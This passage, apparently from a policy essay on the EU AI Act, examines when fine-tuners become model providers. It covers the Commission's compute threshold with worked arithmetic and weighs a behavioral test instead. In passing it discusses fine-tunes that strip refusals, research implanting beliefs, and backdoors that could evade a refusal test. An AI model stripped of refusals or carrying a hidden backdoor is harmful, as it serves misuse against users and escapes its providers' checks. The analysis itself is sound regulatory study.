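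The Act doesn't define when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this as happening only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training requires).

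Small fine-tunes fall far below this threshold. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens processed. Fine-tuning a model on 100 examples of 300 tokens each, with five passes, would process 150,000 tokens, while its pretraining might have covered 15 trillion.

- Tokens processed in fine-tuning: 100 × 300 × 5 = 150,000.
- A third of the tokens processed in pretraining: 5 trillion.
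- Ratio: 5 trillion ÷ 150,000 ≈ 33 million.

The customer could repeat the run 33 million times before reaching the threshold. With LoRA, they could repeat it about 50 million times, because LoRA doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights and needs about a third fewer operations per token. Even training on the 400 million tokens that Jose and Stastny used to implant one belief would fall short of the threshold by a factor of 12,500 on the same assumption.

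Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute may instead use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training an eight-billion-weight model on the 150,000 tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations. The lower threshold is almost five million times that amount.

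The European Commission intended most fine-tuning to be exempt. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and according to its guidelines, few modifications currently meet the criterion. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models alike, and expects it to matter more as people spend more compute on modifications. The guidelines indicate how the Commission will use the enforcement powers it has had since August 2, 2026, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

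In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick reads the guidelines as implicitly leaving the original provider responsible for a model modified below the threshold, even though that provider had no part in the change. Orrick sees an exception when the modifier markets the result under its own name or trademark. For fine-tuning through a company's service, the European Commission says that control of the weights may help determine who counts as having modified the model.

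Modifiers can also have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that contain a model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that adapting a system for a high-risk use can trigger new requirements. Whether it does depends on the system's purpose, not on how much compute the adaptation used. A company that fine-tunes a chat model to screen job applicants could therefore have substantial duties without becoming the model's provider.

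### Judging a modification by its behavior

The experiments on small fine-tunes show that the compute used for a modification is a poor indicator of its effect on the model's behavior. The European Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities. An alternative would be to test the model before and after modification and assign duties according to how much its behavior has changed.

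*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, considers how to decide whether a modified model counts as new. Investigators could compare the capabilities of the original and modified models, or their answers to the same individual questions. They could also use proxies such as the compute and data used in fine-tuning. The Commission drew on the series of studies that includes this one when it wrote the guidelines and chose a proxy.

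Whether removing refusals counts as a significant change depends on whether the law is meant to measure capabilities or risk. Such a fine-tune adds almost nothing to what the model can do, so a capabilities test would show little difference. But it greatly increases what the model will do for an ordinary user, which is arguably what "systemic risk" should cover. The guidelines list risk separately from capabilities, so they could be read as covering this change. The FAQ is narrower and makes the compute criterion the condition.

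The Commission's reasoning partly supports a test based on behavior. The Commission justifies shifting duties to the modifier of a systemic-risk model by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. An original provider can't foresee the details of every small fine-tune either. But researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on a few examples can remove refusals, so a provider that releases a model's weights can anticipate this kind of change and include it in its risk assessment. On that view, keeping responsibility with the original provider makes sense for common attacks, but less so for an unusual backdoor that only the modifier knows about.

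A test of behavior would also cover many people who meant no harm. If the law treated a rise of ten percentage points in harmful answers as a significant change, it would have covered 61% of the models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data, assuming someone had put them on the EU market. Someone who modified an ordinary general-purpose model would have a provider's duties only for the modification. Someone who modified a systemic-risk model would have to notify the Commission and take on all the additional duties, which a small company could hardly manage for every adapter it trains.

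A practical advantage of compute is that developers can calculate it before training. They could run a behavioral test only afterward, and the result could change with the choice of questions, the judge or the random seed. A developer near the limit might have to test every version, and another tester could still reach a different conclusion.

Researchers who study these problems would be especially exposed, because they alter models' behavior on purpose. The Act excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market. This exclusion protects work that stays in the laboratory, but it may not protect researchers who publish the altered weights so that others can check the results. The Act's definition of supply requires a commercial activity, so it might cover a company's research team but not an academic group doing the same work.

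A narrower rule could require a short test of refusals before anyone publishes or sells a modified model, without making whoever modified it a provider. Complying would usually be easy, since a few safety examples can restore refusals lost through harmless fine-tuning, though developers would have to repeat their ordinary tests afterward. The rule would help most with models weakened by accident, because someone who had planted a backdoor could still pass the test.
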